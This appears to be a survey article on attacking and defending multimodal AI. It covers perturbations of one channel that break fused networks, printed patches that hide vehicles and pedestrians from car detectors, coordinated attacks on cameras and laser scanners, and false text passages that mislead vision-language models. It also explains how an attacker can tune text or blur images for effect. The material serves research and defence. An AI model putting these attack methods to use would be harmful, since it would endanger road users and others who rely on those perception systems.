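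An attacker doesn't need to know how the fusion works. Yang, Lin and colleagues also calculated perturbations on a single-channel network, then fed the altered input to the fused network along with two clean channels. Verb accuracy still fell to between 0.5% and 1.5%. In another test, they altered a channel's features after extraction, so the attack could not exploit any weakness in the extractor. Accuracy was 0.3% or lower, which indicates that much of the problem is in the fusion step.

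*On Adversarial Robustness of Large-scale Audio Visual Learning* (2022) gives a theorem to the same effect for networks that combine sound and vision. The theorem guarantees only that an attack on one channel can change the answer on at least one example. The kitchen results are much stronger because the attack worked on almost every example.

### How training comes to favour one channel

Some channels are easier to attack than others, partly because of how networks learn. *Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks* (Zhang, Latham and Saxe, 2024) analyses a simplified network whose layers only multiply and add. Each channel has its own layers before fusion, and the channels share the layers after it. Training starts from small random weights.

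With late fusion, such a network learns one channel first and the other after a delay. The weights in a channel's branch grow faster when they are already large and when the channel covaries strongly with the remaining error. Growth is therefore slow at first and then sudden, and it speeds up first in the branch whose channel has the larger covariance. Fitting that channel leaves less error for the other to explain. With early fusion, both channels feed the same later weights, so growth driven by one channel speeds up learning of the other, and the network learns both at almost the same time.

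The length of the delay depends on the data. Take two channels that are single numbers, A and B, with a correct answer of A + B. If A's standard deviation is r times B's (with r at least 1) and their correlation is ρ, the formula for late fusion reduces to:

t_B / t_A = 1 + (r² − 1)/(1 − ρ²)

Here t_A and t_B are the times at which the network has about half learned each channel. If A varies twice as much as B and the two are uncorrelated, B takes 4 times as long as A. At a correlation of 0.5 it takes 5 times as long, and at 0.9 about 17 times. With perfect correlation, the network never learns B. This complicates security, because the overlap that lets a system check one channel against another also makes the network more likely to underuse one of them.

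The network can learn the less useful channel first. Suppose the correct answer is 0.4 × A + B, with standard deviations of 2 for A and 1 for B. B accounts for more of the variation in the answer (1 against 0.64), but A has the larger covariance with it (1.6 against 1), so the network learns A first.

With plenty of data, the delay does no lasting harm, since the network eventually learns to use both channels. In a simulation with 100 input numbers and only 70 training examples, the late-fusion network began to memorise chance patterns in channel A before it had learned B. Stopping training early would have left a network that used only A, while continuing would have left one that overfitted A and possibly did worse on new data than a single-channel network.

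Networks used in practice are not linear, so Zhang, Latham and Saxe also trained ordinary five-layer networks on pairs of handwritten digits in which noise sometimes covered one image. The slower channel took 1.30 times as long to learn as the faster one when the networks fused the channels in the first layer, and 6.38 times as long when they fused them in the last. In convolutional networks, the ratio rose from 1.04 to 2.53. But on an artificial task in which one channel needed a simple calculation and the other a logical one, early-fusion networks sometimes failed to learn the logical part, while late-fusion networks always succeeded.

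Later studies found the same competition in larger systems. In *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion* (2025), the visual part of a jointly trained network stayed below 48% accuracy but reached 53.4% when trained alone. *SiMO* (2026) describes a laser-and-camera system that did worse after joint training than its laser channel alone. It attributes this to the laser branch learning quickly, because laser points give three-dimensional positions directly, and holding back the camera branch. Changes to training can partly compensate. *MILES* (2025) measures each channel's contribution after every pass through the data and adjusts the learning rate of the dominant channel only. *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026), however, cites a theoretical result that rebalancing the updates cannot fully remove a bias left by an early single-channel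 phase.

### From over-reliance to easier attacks

Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, connected this bias to attacks. In a network with two channels and a linear final layer, the lead of the correct answer over its closest rival is

lead = c₁ζ₁ + c₂ζ₂ + β

where ζ is a channel's margin (how clearly its features separate the two answers), c is the factor by which the final layer multiplies that margin, and β is a constant. A further number, τ, limits how fast a channel's margin can change when its input changes. An attacker who alters only channel 1 must change it by at least lead/(c₁τ₁) to flip the answer.

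Suppose both margins are 2 and β is 0. Channel 1 has a factor of 3 and a τ of 2, while channel 2 has a factor of 1 and a τ of 1. The lead is then 3 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 8. No change to channel 1 smaller than 8/(3 × 2), or about 1.3, can flip the answer, while a change to channel 2 must be at least 8. Joint training can create this gap by giving the preferred channel a large factor and leaving the neglected one with a small margin. The preferred channel is a good target only if it is also fragile, because a large factor can go with a small τ. The proposed remedy is to enlarge the neglected channel's margin during training and then adjust the factors.

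Over-reliance on one channel cannot fully explain these failures. If the kitchen network had relied on sound alone, attacks on its frames would have done nothing, yet an attack on any of its three channels brought its performance close to zero. The averaged networks also failed, even though their channels were not trained together and so could not have crowded each other out. Adding up scores with no limit on their size is enough to make every channel vulnerable, although joint training can make one of them easier to attack.

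### Attacking a car's less important sensor

Many self-driving systems combine cameras with a laser scanner to find the objects around the car. The laser matters more for this task. Cheng and colleagues compare published versions of one detector, BEVFusion-PKU, whose mean average precision (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.227 with cameras alone, 0.649 with the laser alone and 0.679 with both. Random noise also harmed fused detectors less in the camera images than in the laser data. The researchers still attacked the cameras because a printed patch is much cheaper than equipment for faking laser returns.

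The method first finds where a detector is sensitive. An optimisation program can alter any part of the camera images but is penalised for the area it alters, so the changes end up where they most disrupt detection. Four of the six camera-and-laser detectors were sensitive mainly to changes on the objects themselves. The other two, BEVFusion-PKU and BEVFusion-MIT, were sensitive to changes across the whole scene, including empty road.

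A patch of 2 by 2.5 metres on the road, seven metres ahead of the car, was enough to hide the objects around it from those two models. BEVFusion-PKU's score on the test scene fell from 0.824 to 0.353, and its average precision for pedestrians fell from 0.990 to 0.242. BEVFusion-MIT's score fell from 0.886 to 0.553. The road patch had almost no effect on the other four models.

A patch on the object itself worked against all six fusion detectors. With a one-metre square on the back of a vehicle, their average confidence in detecting that vehicle fell from 0.728 to 0.156, below the 0.3 needed to count as a detection. Other objects were unaffected. The laser data in all these tests were genuine and showed the vehicle where it was. Under the same attack, a camera-only detector lost 90% of its confidence and the fusion detectors lost between 69% and 89%, so the laser gave only a little protection.

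Testing with random noise understates this danger because the noise's effects on the features largely cancel out, whereas an optimised patch pushes all the features in a harmful direction. A channel that adds little to average accuracy can therefore determine the output in a particular case, if an attacker can make the change Δ large enough to offset a small weight w.

The evidence has practical limits, as the patches were optimised for known detectors and no real car drove towards one. In the physical test, the researchers photographed three pedestrians near a printed road patch and replaced the front-camera images in recorded data with these photographs, leaving the laser scans unchanged. Detection confidence fell from 0.672 to 0.217. In another test, the road patch worked up to about nine metres away and did almost nothing at ten. The researchers did not attack Apollo, which fuses the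 finished detections of separate models. In Apollo, a camera attack would alter only the camera's detections, and the result would depend on how much weight the system gives them.

Cheng and colleagues traced the whole-scene weakness to the part of the network that processes the images. Both affected detectors used a transformer, which relates distant parts of an image. The other four used a convolutional network, which works on small neighbourhoods. When the researchers retrained BEVFusion-MIT with a convolutional network, the sensitive areas shrank towards the objects. This should help against patches on the road, but it leaves patches on the objects as effective as before.

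An attacker may also succeed without knowing the detector's internals. *Agent-OBJ* (2026) designs three-dimensional objects that evade camera-and-laser detectors, using only the detectors' confidence scores.

### Finding and excluding the odd channel

The defence that Yang, Lin and colleagues propose adds two parts to an existing network. An odd-one-out network compares the features from all k channels and gives k + 1 probabilities. The first k are the probabilities that each channel in turn has been altered, and the last is the probability that none has. The usual fusion layer gives way to k + 1 branches. Branch i combines every channel except i, and the last branch combines them all. The output is the sum of the branches' results, weighted by the probabilities:

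output = o₁e₁ + o₂e₂ + … + o_{k+1}e_{k+1}

where e is a branch's result and o the matching probability. If the odd-one-out network gives a probability of 0.9 that the sound is corrupted, 90% of the weight goes to the branch that never receives the sound. The remaining 10% goes to branches that do, so a little of the corruption can still get through.

Training repeats the following steps:

1. Take a clean example and extract its features. Penalise the odd-one-out network unless it reports that nothing has changed, and the fusion branches unless they produce the right answer.
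2. For each channel in turn, calculate the perturbation that does the most damage to the current network, with the defence in place. Extract the features again, and penalise the odd-one-out network unless it names that channel, and the branches unless the answer is still right.
3. Add up all the penalties and update the odd-one-out network and the fusion layers. The feature extractors stay fixed.

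Each attack targets the latest version of the defended network, so the defence cannot work just by recognising old attacks. In the final tests, the attacker also had full knowledge of the defence.

Under attack, the defended network got between 46.5% and 48.5% of the verbs right, while ordinary fusion had got almost none right. Average precision for cars was between 85.1 and 89.8, and accuracy on the reviews was between 66.1% and 73.2%. These figures are fairly close to those of the networks that never received the attacked channel. Accuracy on clean inputs hardly fell, and the largest loss was about three points, for cars.

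Two earlier defences also trained the fusion step on corrupted inputs, but without asking it to name the odd channel. Compared with the better of the two, the gains were 7.8 to 25.2 points on kitchen actions, 19.7 to 48.2 on street objects and 1.6 to 6.7 on reviews. (The smallest gain on reviews in the detailed results is in fact about 2.6.)

The odd-one-out network works better when the channels overlap more. In street scenes, where all three channels show the same objects, it correctly identified the attacked channel or the absence of an attack at least 93% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In kitchen videos, where sound and motion often carry different information, it recognised only 66.8% of clean inputs as clean. Those false alarms reduced accuracy only slightly because two clean channels are usually about as useful as three.

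In a control test, the researchers replaced the odd-one-out network's outputs with random ones. The kitchen network then scored zero under attack, so its defence depends entirely on finding the attacked channel. On reviews with altered sound, the random version scored 74.5%, slightly more than the real one. Much of the improvement on reviews therefore seems to come from training the fusion branches on attacked examples, and less from detecting the attack.

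Leaving the extractors fixed saves a lot of computation in some cases. Only 3.3% of the street-scene network's parameters had to be retrained, but in the kitchen network the retrained part was larger than the extractors.

The more common alternative is adversarial training of the whole network, but training against attacks on one channel can make a network less robust to attacks on the others, according to a finding cited in the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026). *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by measuring each channel's vulnerability during training. For a small perturbation, the possible rise in the loss is roughly the size of a channel's features multiplied by the size of the loss gradient with respect to them. The method penalises the gradient, with the strongest correction for the most vulnerable channel.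 It doesn't penalise the features, because the network could then lower the penalty by shrinking them to nothing. Robustness improved by 12.73%, 22.21% and 11.19% on three datasets, but the attacks altered extracted features, not the original images or sounds.

### A provable limit on what an attacker can do

Both defences have been shown to work only against the attacks their designers tried. *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) notes that stronger attacks have broken most defences of this kind, with adversarial training as an exception. The paper's method, also called MMCert, gives a guarantee that holds for every attack within a stated limit, including attacks on all channels at once.

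MMCert treats each channel as a collection of elements, such as pixels, video frames or moments of sound. For each input, it draws a small random sample of elements from every channel and runs the network on that sample alone. It repeats this many times and returns the most frequent answer.

The guarantee follows from counting. Suppose a channel has n elements, the attacker can change r of them, and each sample takes s of the n. The probability that a sample contains no changed element from that channel is C(n − r, s)/C(n, s), where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s elements from n. Multiplying this probability over all channels gives p, the share of samples that the attack cannot affect. At worst, the attacker switches all the remaining samples from the leading answer to the runner-up. The leader then loses at most 1 − p of the votes and the runner-up gains the same amount, so the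 result cannot change if the original lead is greater than 2(1 − p).

Wang and colleagues tested MMCert on recognising emotions from 108 video frames and 79,380 audio frames. Each sample contained 5 video frames and 1,000 audio frames. If an attacker can alter 8 frames in each channel, a sample has about a 0.61 chance of containing no altered frames, and the most common prediction across samples is safe if it leads the runner-up by 78 percentage points. Against this attack, MMCert guaranteed a correct answer for more than 40% of the test cases. An older method, which draws one sample from the pooled frames of both channels, guaranteed none.

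With 10 altered frames in each channel, the required lead rose to about 93 points and the guaranteed share dropped to zero. The sudden drop is probably due to the number of samples. The researchers had to estimate the true vote shares from 100 runs of the network, and even a unanimous result from 100 runs cannot establish a lead that large at the 99.9% confidence they required.

The guarantee requires considerable computation and leaves the network little data in each run. Each answer takes 100 runs, and each run uses about 5% of the video and 1.3% of the sound. In a second test, on finding the road in camera and depth images, the samples contained 1.9% of the camera pixels and 0.2% of the depth pixels. Networks do badly on such small samples unless they train on them, so the researchers had to retrain theirs. They also found that it helps to sample fewer elements from the channel that the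 attacker can change more.

MMCert assumes a limit on how many elements an attacker changes, but not on how much each one changes. It can therefore cover a few frames the attacker has replaced completely. It offers no protection against the perturbations in the kitchen tests, which could change every pixel slightly, because every sample would then contain altered elements.

In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) extended guarantees to cover replaced words in a text together with small changes across a whole image. They tested their method on filters that look for unsafe combinations of text and image. Jain and colleagues still consider such guarantees difficult to obtain for complete multimodal language models, which also generate long answers and follow instructions.

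### Two channels, three channels and two corrupted ones

The odd-one-out defence needs at least three channels. With two, a disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which channel to exclude. If one sensor reads 0 and the other reads 10, the readings fit a corrupted first sensor as well as a corrupted second one. Cheng and colleagues make the same point about cameras and lasers, noting that a system could raise an alarm when the two disagree, but it would still be unclear which to follow.

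Control theory has a general version of this argument. According to the survey *Sparsity in control problems* (2026), one can recover the true state of a linear system with s attacked sensors only if the system stays observable after any 2s sensors are removed, meaning that the remaining sensors still determine its state. The factor of two arises because two different states can each be consistent with the same readings if a different set of s sensors is assumed to be attacked. Together those sets may include 2s sensors, so at least one more is needed to tell the two states apart.

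If every sensor measures the same quantity, recovering the state when s sensors are attacked requires 2s + 1 sensors, or three for one attacked sensor and five for two. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) explains that this condition is also sufficient when the measurements contain no noise. *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (2014) shows that recovery is impossible once an attacker controls half or more of the sensors, because several states fit the same measurements.

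When two channels disagree, outside knowledge can take the place of a third. If the designers know that an attacker at the roadside can reach the camera but not the laser scanner, a disagreement suggests that the camera is wrong. The system can also reject a channel that implies something physically impossible, such as a truck vanishing between two frames. Without such knowledge, the system can still do something that is safe whichever channel is wrong, as when the lane-marking check in the GPS case stopped the car.

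Three channels are enough only if they can fail separately, and in the street-scene test, two of them may not. The colour channel and the stereo depth map both come from camera images. Yang, Lin and colleagues digitally altered one of these channels and left the other clean, but a patch on a real truck would appear in the colour image and in both of the images used for depth. It could corrupt both channels at once and leave the laser as the odd one out.

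If two of three channels are corrupted and give different wrong answers, all three channels give different answers, and the system can at least detect that there is no majority. If both give the same wrong answer, the accurate channel looks like the corrupted one, and a defence that excludes the channel that differs from the others would remove the only correct evidence. Yang, Lin and colleagues designed their method for one attacked channel and left attacks on several to future work.

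Attackers have tried for some years to make sensors agree on a false reading. *AdvMTO* (2026) lists earlier objects that mislead a camera and a laser scanner together, and attacks on systems that also use radar. Its own method designs an object that detectors miss, by calculating what the camera and the laser would each record from it. The calculation includes earlier moments in time because many detectors also use past frames. If the attack succeeds, the two sensors don't contradict each other, so a consistency check between them has no discrepancy to detect.

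*Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (2026) tested the equivalent attack on the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5-7B. Separate optimisations pushed both channels towards the same false answer, and without a defence the attack succeeded 86.4% of the time. Inside the model, a measure of how the two channels combine averaged +0.42 for normal inputs and −0.31 for attacked ones, although both channels favoured the same answer. The FlowGuard defence detects this difference by comparing the full range of probabilities that the model assigns, rather than only its top answer.

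This doesn't overturn the limit from control theory, which assumes that an attacker can choose any readings. FlowGuard relies on optimised inputs looking unusual inside the network. An ordinary photograph of the wrong place, with an ordinary matching caption, might not look unusual.

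## A false text passage beside a clear image

Text may mislead a multimodal language model without any optimisation. When a sentence contradicts the picture next to it, the model often repeats the sentence. In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens and called the pattern "blind faith in text".

The researchers took 5,500 questions about everyday photographs, scanned documents, mathematical figures and screenshots of websites. They paired each question in turn with a text supporting the right answer, a text supporting a wrong answer, and an irrelevant text. GPT-4o wrote the first two kinds of text, and the irrelevant ones came from Wikipedia. Each text was preceded by a warning that it might be irrelevant or wrong. As a check, the researchers gave some models the false texts about photographs without the photographs, and GPT-4o got only 18% of the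 questions right.

Their text preference ratio measures modality preference on questions that a model answers differently from the image alone and from the text alone. It is the number of answers given with both inputs that match the text-only answer, divided by the number that match either the text-only or the image-only answer. The table gives results for six of the ten models, in percent.

| Model | Photographs: image alone | With false text | Text preference | Documents: image alone | With false text | Text preference |
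|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9 | 68.2 | 9.6 | 87.0 | 84.6 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o | 78.4 | 70.8 | 27.1 | 85.0 | 73.6 | 18.0 |
| Claude Haiku | 50.1 | 25.5 | 82.7 | 68.8 | 40.2 | 47.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5 | 50.8 | 29.2 | 90.5 | 57.5 | 37.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 83.0 | 42.9 | 67.6 | 64.0 | 15.1 | 82.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5 | 28.7 | 85.5 | 53.6 | 10.0 | 87.8 |

"Blind faith" fits the LLaVA models but not Claude Sonnet, which false text hardly affected. Qwen2-VL-7B's text preference on photographs was only 29%, yet its accuracy fell by 35 points. Text preference alone can miss some of the damage because the ratio excludes answers that match neither channel's answer exactly.

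The website questions are the closest to a real attack. A phishing detector may use both a screenshot and the HTML to identify the brand a page presents, and the attacker writes the HTML. False brand names in the HTML lowered the accuracy of the open model Molmo-7B-D from 87.4% to 41.4%, but did not lower the accuracy of GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet.

Telling Qwen2-VL-7B to focus on the image instead of the text helped little, lowering its average text preference from 16.8% to 14.2%. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, some with true and some with false text, helped much more. It raised LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy on photographs with false text from 28.7% to 71.3%, though accuracy with true text fell from 92.3% to 87.6%. Such a large change after so little training suggests that the model's design does not fix the preference.

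Deng and colleagues suggest that this bias toward text comes from the training data. In their analysis, an upper bound on a model's error with multimodal inputs contains the term ε·N/(N + M), where N is the number of text-only training examples, M is the number of multimodal ones, and ε reflects the difference between the two kinds of data. If N is nine times M, this term is 0.9ε, while the corresponding term for text-only inputs is 0.1ε. The analysis makes the explanation plausible but doesn't prove it, because the actual error can be far below the upper bound.

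### How blur changes the outcome of a conflict

The blur experiment by Pan and colleagues used 2,000 photographs, each paired with a paragraph that contradicted it. With clear images, the paragraphs lowered accuracy even more in three other open models than in Qwen3-VL-8B, the model used in the blur test. The three models answered 82.5% to 86.8% of the questions in line with the image without the paragraphs, but only 30.1% to 33.5% with them. Paragraphs that agreed with the image raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy to 94.5%, so adding text was not harmful in itself.

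The full results for Qwen3-VL-8B show how the balance shifted at each level of blur (figures in percent):

| Blur radius, pixels | Image alone: correct | In conflict: image's answer | In conflict: text's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.4 | 47.3 | 42.2 |
| 2 | 84.1 | 40.0 | 49.3 |
| 5 | 77.4 | 14.1 | 74.0 |
| 10 | 65.1 | 3.2 | 84.7 |

At a radius of 5, the model's accuracy fell by 8 points when it had only the image, but by 33 points when the text contradicted the image. One likely reason is that accuracy doesn't measure margins. A model that scores "running" slightly above "standing still" is counted as correct, just like one that scores it far above. When a paragraph supports "standing still", a small margin is no longer enough. Predicting the outcome therefore requires knowing how strongly each channel supports its answer.

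### Adding the evidence

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, built such a prediction from research on human perception. Let a_T be the answer that the text supports and a_V the answer that the image supports. The model's preference is the natural logarithm of the odds between them:

s = log [P(a_T) / P(a_V)]

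If s is 0, the two answers are equally likely. A positive s favours the text's answer, whose probability against its rival is 1/(1 + e^−s). The researchers predict s with a weighted sum:

s = β_T·e_T + β_V·e_V + π_0

Here π_0 is the model's prior preference, before it has seen any evidence. For example, a model asked for the colour of the sky may favour "blue" over "gray" without a picture. The evidence strengths e_T and e_V are the amounts by which the text alone and the image alone shift the log-odds away from π_0. Since the image supports a_V, e_V is normally negative. The weights β_T and β_V determine how much each channel's evidence counts when both are present.

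Four measurements supply the numbers:

1. Give the model the question alone. The log-odds between the two answers are π_0.
2. Give it the question and the text. Subtract π_0 from the resulting log-odds to get e_T.
3. Give it the question and the image, and subtract π_0 again to get e_V.
4. Give it everything. The result is the actual s, which the formula has to predict.

In all of these steps, the researchers calculate the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to each of the two answers and take the difference, without having the model write an answer.

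The sum follows from Bayes' rule, under which the log-odds after seeing evidence equal the prior log-odds plus the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. That ratio compares how probable the evidence would be under each answer. If the text and the image are independent once the answer is known, their ratios multiply, so the logarithms add. An ideal observer would give both a weight of 1. The fitted weights allow for integration bias, which Barua and colleagues express as β_T/β_V. A ratio above 1 means text evidence counts for more than equally strong image evidence.

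### The test against rival rules

The test used 2,765 questions in which text and image supported different answers. Of these, 2,000 were about photographs and documents and came with false passages from Deng and colleagues' tests. The other 765 were about real-world scenes, and Gemini 3 Flash wrote their false passages. The researchers degraded each channel in six steps, blurring the images by up to 32 pixels and replacing up to 100% of the words with random ones. Combining each level of blur with each level of word replacement gave 36 conditions per question.

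They fitted the two weights separately for each model and dataset, using only the 11 conditions in which at least one channel was intact. They then predicted s for new questions in the other 25 conditions, where both channels were degraded. The table shows each rule's R², the share of the variation in s that it accounts for, averaged over the three datasets.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma3-4B | GLM-4.6V-Flash |
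|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the more confident channel | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Add the evidence, both weights 1 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Add the evidence, fitted weights | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Same, plus an interaction term | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |

The poor fit of the first rule is evidence that these models blend the channels rather than switch to the more confident one. Adding the interaction term, which lets the weight of the text depend on how strongly the image favours an answer, did not improve the fit. In a separate comparison, a random forest, which can learn almost any relationship between the same three measurements and s, raised R² by at most 0.015. Most of the remaining error, which is largest for Gemma, therefore seems to come from something the single-channel measurements don't capture.

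To test whether the good fit depended on the kind of damage, the researchers blacked out up to 100% of the pixels and had an AI model rewrite the passages to support their answers less and less while remaining fluent. A passage about a skier first described a brand name as "clearly visible" on the skis, then mentioned only partial lettering, and finally no brand. They measured e_T and e_V again but kept the old weights, which predicted nearly as well as newly fitted ones, with a loss in R² of at most 0.021. This is the best evidence that the weights describe the models and are not just a product of the fitting.

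All four models are small. The researchers repeated the work on versions with 7, 9 and 12 billion parameters, where the sum fitted about as well (0.76 to 0.87), but they didn't test large commercial models. The larger versions of Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma gave text relatively less weight, so the ratios measured here may not hold for models many times their size.

The score s is also only a proxy for what a user would see. When the models could reason before choosing between the two answers, their choice matched the sign of s in 75% to 82% of cases. These figures exclude the cases, a fifth to a quarter of the total, in which a model changed its answer when the options swapped letters.

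### Why text can win when the image counts for more

The fitted weights favour text in some models and the image in others. Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash gave text 0.56 to 0.68 times the weight of the image. Gemma3-4B weighted the two about equally or slightly favoured text, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B favoured text, giving it up to 1.45 times the weight of the image. But in every model and dataset, the intact passages supplied 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the clear images. A passage states its answer outright, while the model has to work out what an image shows.

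Suppose e_T is 3, e_V is −1.5, β_T is 0.6, β_V is 1 and π_0 is 0. Then

s = 0.6 × 3 + 1 × (−1.5) + 0 = 0.3

and the text's answer has a probability of 57%, although the model gives the image more weight. If blur halves the image evidence to −0.75, s rises to 1.05 and the probability to 74%. From the image alone, the model would still favour the right answer, with a probability of 82% before the blur and 68% after it. This is the pattern in Pan and colleagues' results, on a smaller scale.

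For this reason, the same model can favour the image on one dataset and the text on another. On documents, the weighted text evidence in Qwen3.5-4B was on average 0.95 times the weighted image evidence, and the model favoured the image. On real-world scenes the ratio was 1.94, and the model favoured the text. It gave the image more weight than the text in both cases. Barua and colleagues conclude that the "blind faith" reported in 2025 was largely a result of strong textual evidence, which a model's weights can amplify or offset. The effect is therefore partly due to the test's design, because GPT-4o had written each passage so that the question could be answered without the image.

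### What an attacker or a defender can change

The table changes one number at a time in the worked example.

| Change | s | Probability of the text's answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 57% |
| Image evidence halved | 1.05 | 74% |
| Image evidence removed | 1.8 | 86% |
| Text evidence doubled | 2.1 | 89% |
| False answer more plausible beforehand (π_0 = 1) | 1.3 | 79% |
| Text weight halved | −0.6 | 35% |
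| Image evidence doubled | −1.2 | 23% |
| Text ignored | −1.5 | 18% |

An attacker who controls only the text can make the false statement more explicit, or choose a falsehood to which the model already assigns a high probability. It also helps to choose a question about an image that gives weak evidence even when sharp, or one that loses its evidence with slight blurring. On documents, where the answer is often in small print, a blur of 2 pixels was enough to move Qwen3.5-4B from the image's answer to the text's.

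An attacker who can also degrade the image gains most against a model that relies heavily on images. In the example, removing one unit of image evidence raises s by 1, while adding one unit of text evidence raises it by 0.6. Degrading the image can raise the text's answer to at most 86%, the level it reaches when no image evidence is left. Going further would require stronger text or an image that supports the false answer.

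The main lesson for a defender is to measure evidence and weights separately. The model in the example follows false text in 57% of cases even though it gives text less weight than the image, so that rate alone doesn't show that text is weighted too heavily. Ignoring the text would still leave an 18% chance of the wrong answer, because the image alone isn't conclusive, and would also discard true text. Doubling the image evidence, perhaps with a sharper image or a better image encoder, reduces the error almost as much and keeps the text useful.

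The single-channel measurements could also serve as an alarm, since they reveal when the text and image support different answers. However, they require extra runs and access to the model's probabilities, and they can't show which channel is corrupt. The models that Barua and colleagues tested seem to lack such an alarm, because a contradiction between the channels did not noticeably reduce the weight of either. Apollo's position filter, by contrast, tests whether a reading is plausible before using it.

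These experiments did not use optimised attacks. Blur, blacked-out pixels and random words weaken a channel without directing it towards a chosen answer. An adversarial perturbation like those in the kitchen-video tests could make e_V positive, so that the image supported the false answer. It is unknown whether the same weights would hold in that case. The passages were also ordinary false statements, and an attacker who tested many wordings could probably find more effective ones.

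### Preferences that reverse with the order of the inputs

*Same Semantics, Different Outcome* presents results that seem hard to reconcile with stable weights. It tested 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on questions with two false passages that supported different answers. The models received one passage as ordinary text and the other as a picture of text. The researchers kept only questions for which a model had given the same correct answer five times without any passage, so its own knowledge supported a third answer. They then measured preference as

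gap = 100 × (I − T)/(I + T)

where I and T are the rates at which the model followed the picture and the text. A gap of 100 means that it only ever followed the picture, and −100 that it only ever followed the text.

| Model | ConflictQA: picture first | ConflictQA: text first | NQ-SWAP: picture first | NQ-SWAP: text first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79 | 85 | 4 | 19 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 63 | 4 | 7 |
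| OmniVinci | −65 | 87 | 1 | −1 |
| InternVL3-8B | −93 | 59 | −47 | 22 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | −95 | −95 | −79 | −76 |

On the ConflictQA dataset, reversing the order changed the preferred channel in eight of the 13 models, usually in favour of whichever came second. The preference also depended on the dataset. Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly favoured pictures on ConflictQA but only slightly on NQ-SWAP. The passages in ConflictQA are separate pieces of writing, while those in NQ-SWAP are nearly identical except for the answer.

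The form of the evidence mattered even without a competing passage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more likely to accept a false passage when it was shown as a picture than when it was given as text, with gaps of 43 and 23 on the two datasets. GPT-4o was more likely to accept the picture version on one dataset and the text version on the other.

The study's conclusion that preference is an artifact of the test is fair for most of the models, at least with pictures of text, the only images tested. It is too strong for LLaVA-v1.6-7B, which favoured text in every condition.

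Results with photographs are similarly unstable. In the benchmarks that Pan and colleagues used, Qwen3-VL-8B followed the image in 93% of conflicts over the colour of simple shapes, but in 67% and 47% of conflicts on two sets of photographs. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so in only 7% of the shape-colour conflicts.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Judgments*, isolated the effect of order by swapping only the positions of the text and the attachment, keeping the instructions first and the question last. With photographs, three models chose the image's answer 12 to 28 percentage points more often when the image came after the false text. With speech recordings, the gain was 10 to 28 points for three other models. When the text was unrelated to the question, the swap changed the results by less than 6 points, so order matters mainly when the channels compete. In the photograph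 tests, at least 89% of the effect remained when the models were told to prioritise the image in a conflict.

This contradicts Deng and colleagues, who found that putting the image last made one model follow the text more. Li and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the prompt, because in Deng's 2025 test the task instructions and the warning about unreliable text moved with the text. On 807 questions, moving the image to the end lowered the share of image-based answers by 28.6 percentage points in that layout, but raised it by 9.5 points when the same instructions stayed in front.

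### Whether both accounts can hold

The weighted sum would predict much of the instability. A preference results from the sum, so it can reverse when the evidence changes, even if the weights don't. Megagon Labs found that models asked whether two points in a network were connected followed the text for networks with fewer than 10 links and almost always followed the picture for those with 32 or more. Models that did badly with text alone also tended to follow the picture when they had both. Weaker text evidence could explain these results without any change in the weights, but testing this would require measuring e_T and e_V at each level of difficulty.

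Changing the form of the evidence may work the same way. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, the researchers cut up images the way LLaVA does before feeding them to Qwen2.5-VL. Its gap on NQ-SWAP moved from 10 to −37, close to LLaVA's −35, although the model was unchanged. The most likely explanation is that the images became harder to read, which would lower their evidence strength, but the researchers did not measure it.

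The results in *Which Source Wins?* are harder to interpret. Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026) degraded either the image or the text in conflicts over arithmetic problems and charts. On arithmetic, five of six open models reacted more strongly to damaged text than to damaged images. On 229 charts with contradicting reports, all six, along with the commercial models GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash, reacted more strongly to damaged charts. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much each kind of damage reduced accuracy, so the weights might depend on the task. But Pan and colleagues' blur results show that accuracy can stay high while a channel loses most of its influence, so the adjustment may not have removed all the differences in evidence strength.

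The main difficulty for the weighted sum is the order of the channels. Barua and colleagues measure e_T and e_V with one channel at a time, so swapping their order cannot change either value. It also cannot change π_0, which comes from the question alone. If the order changes s, then either the weights must depend on the order or the formula needs another term. We can't tell which from their experiments, because the image always came before the text.

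When they added a constant to the formula, the constant favoured the text in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by 0.08 to 0.60. The text came last in every prompt, so the constant could reflect a small advantage for the later position, though it could also have other causes.

The effect can be large enough to decide a conflict. For photographs, Li and colleagues found that moving the image to the end shifted the log-odds towards it by 0.65 to 4.77, depending on the model and dataset. In the worked example, a shift of 0.65 would cut the probability of the text's answer from 57% to 41%. (The two studies calculate log-odds differently, so this only illustrates the size of the effect.)

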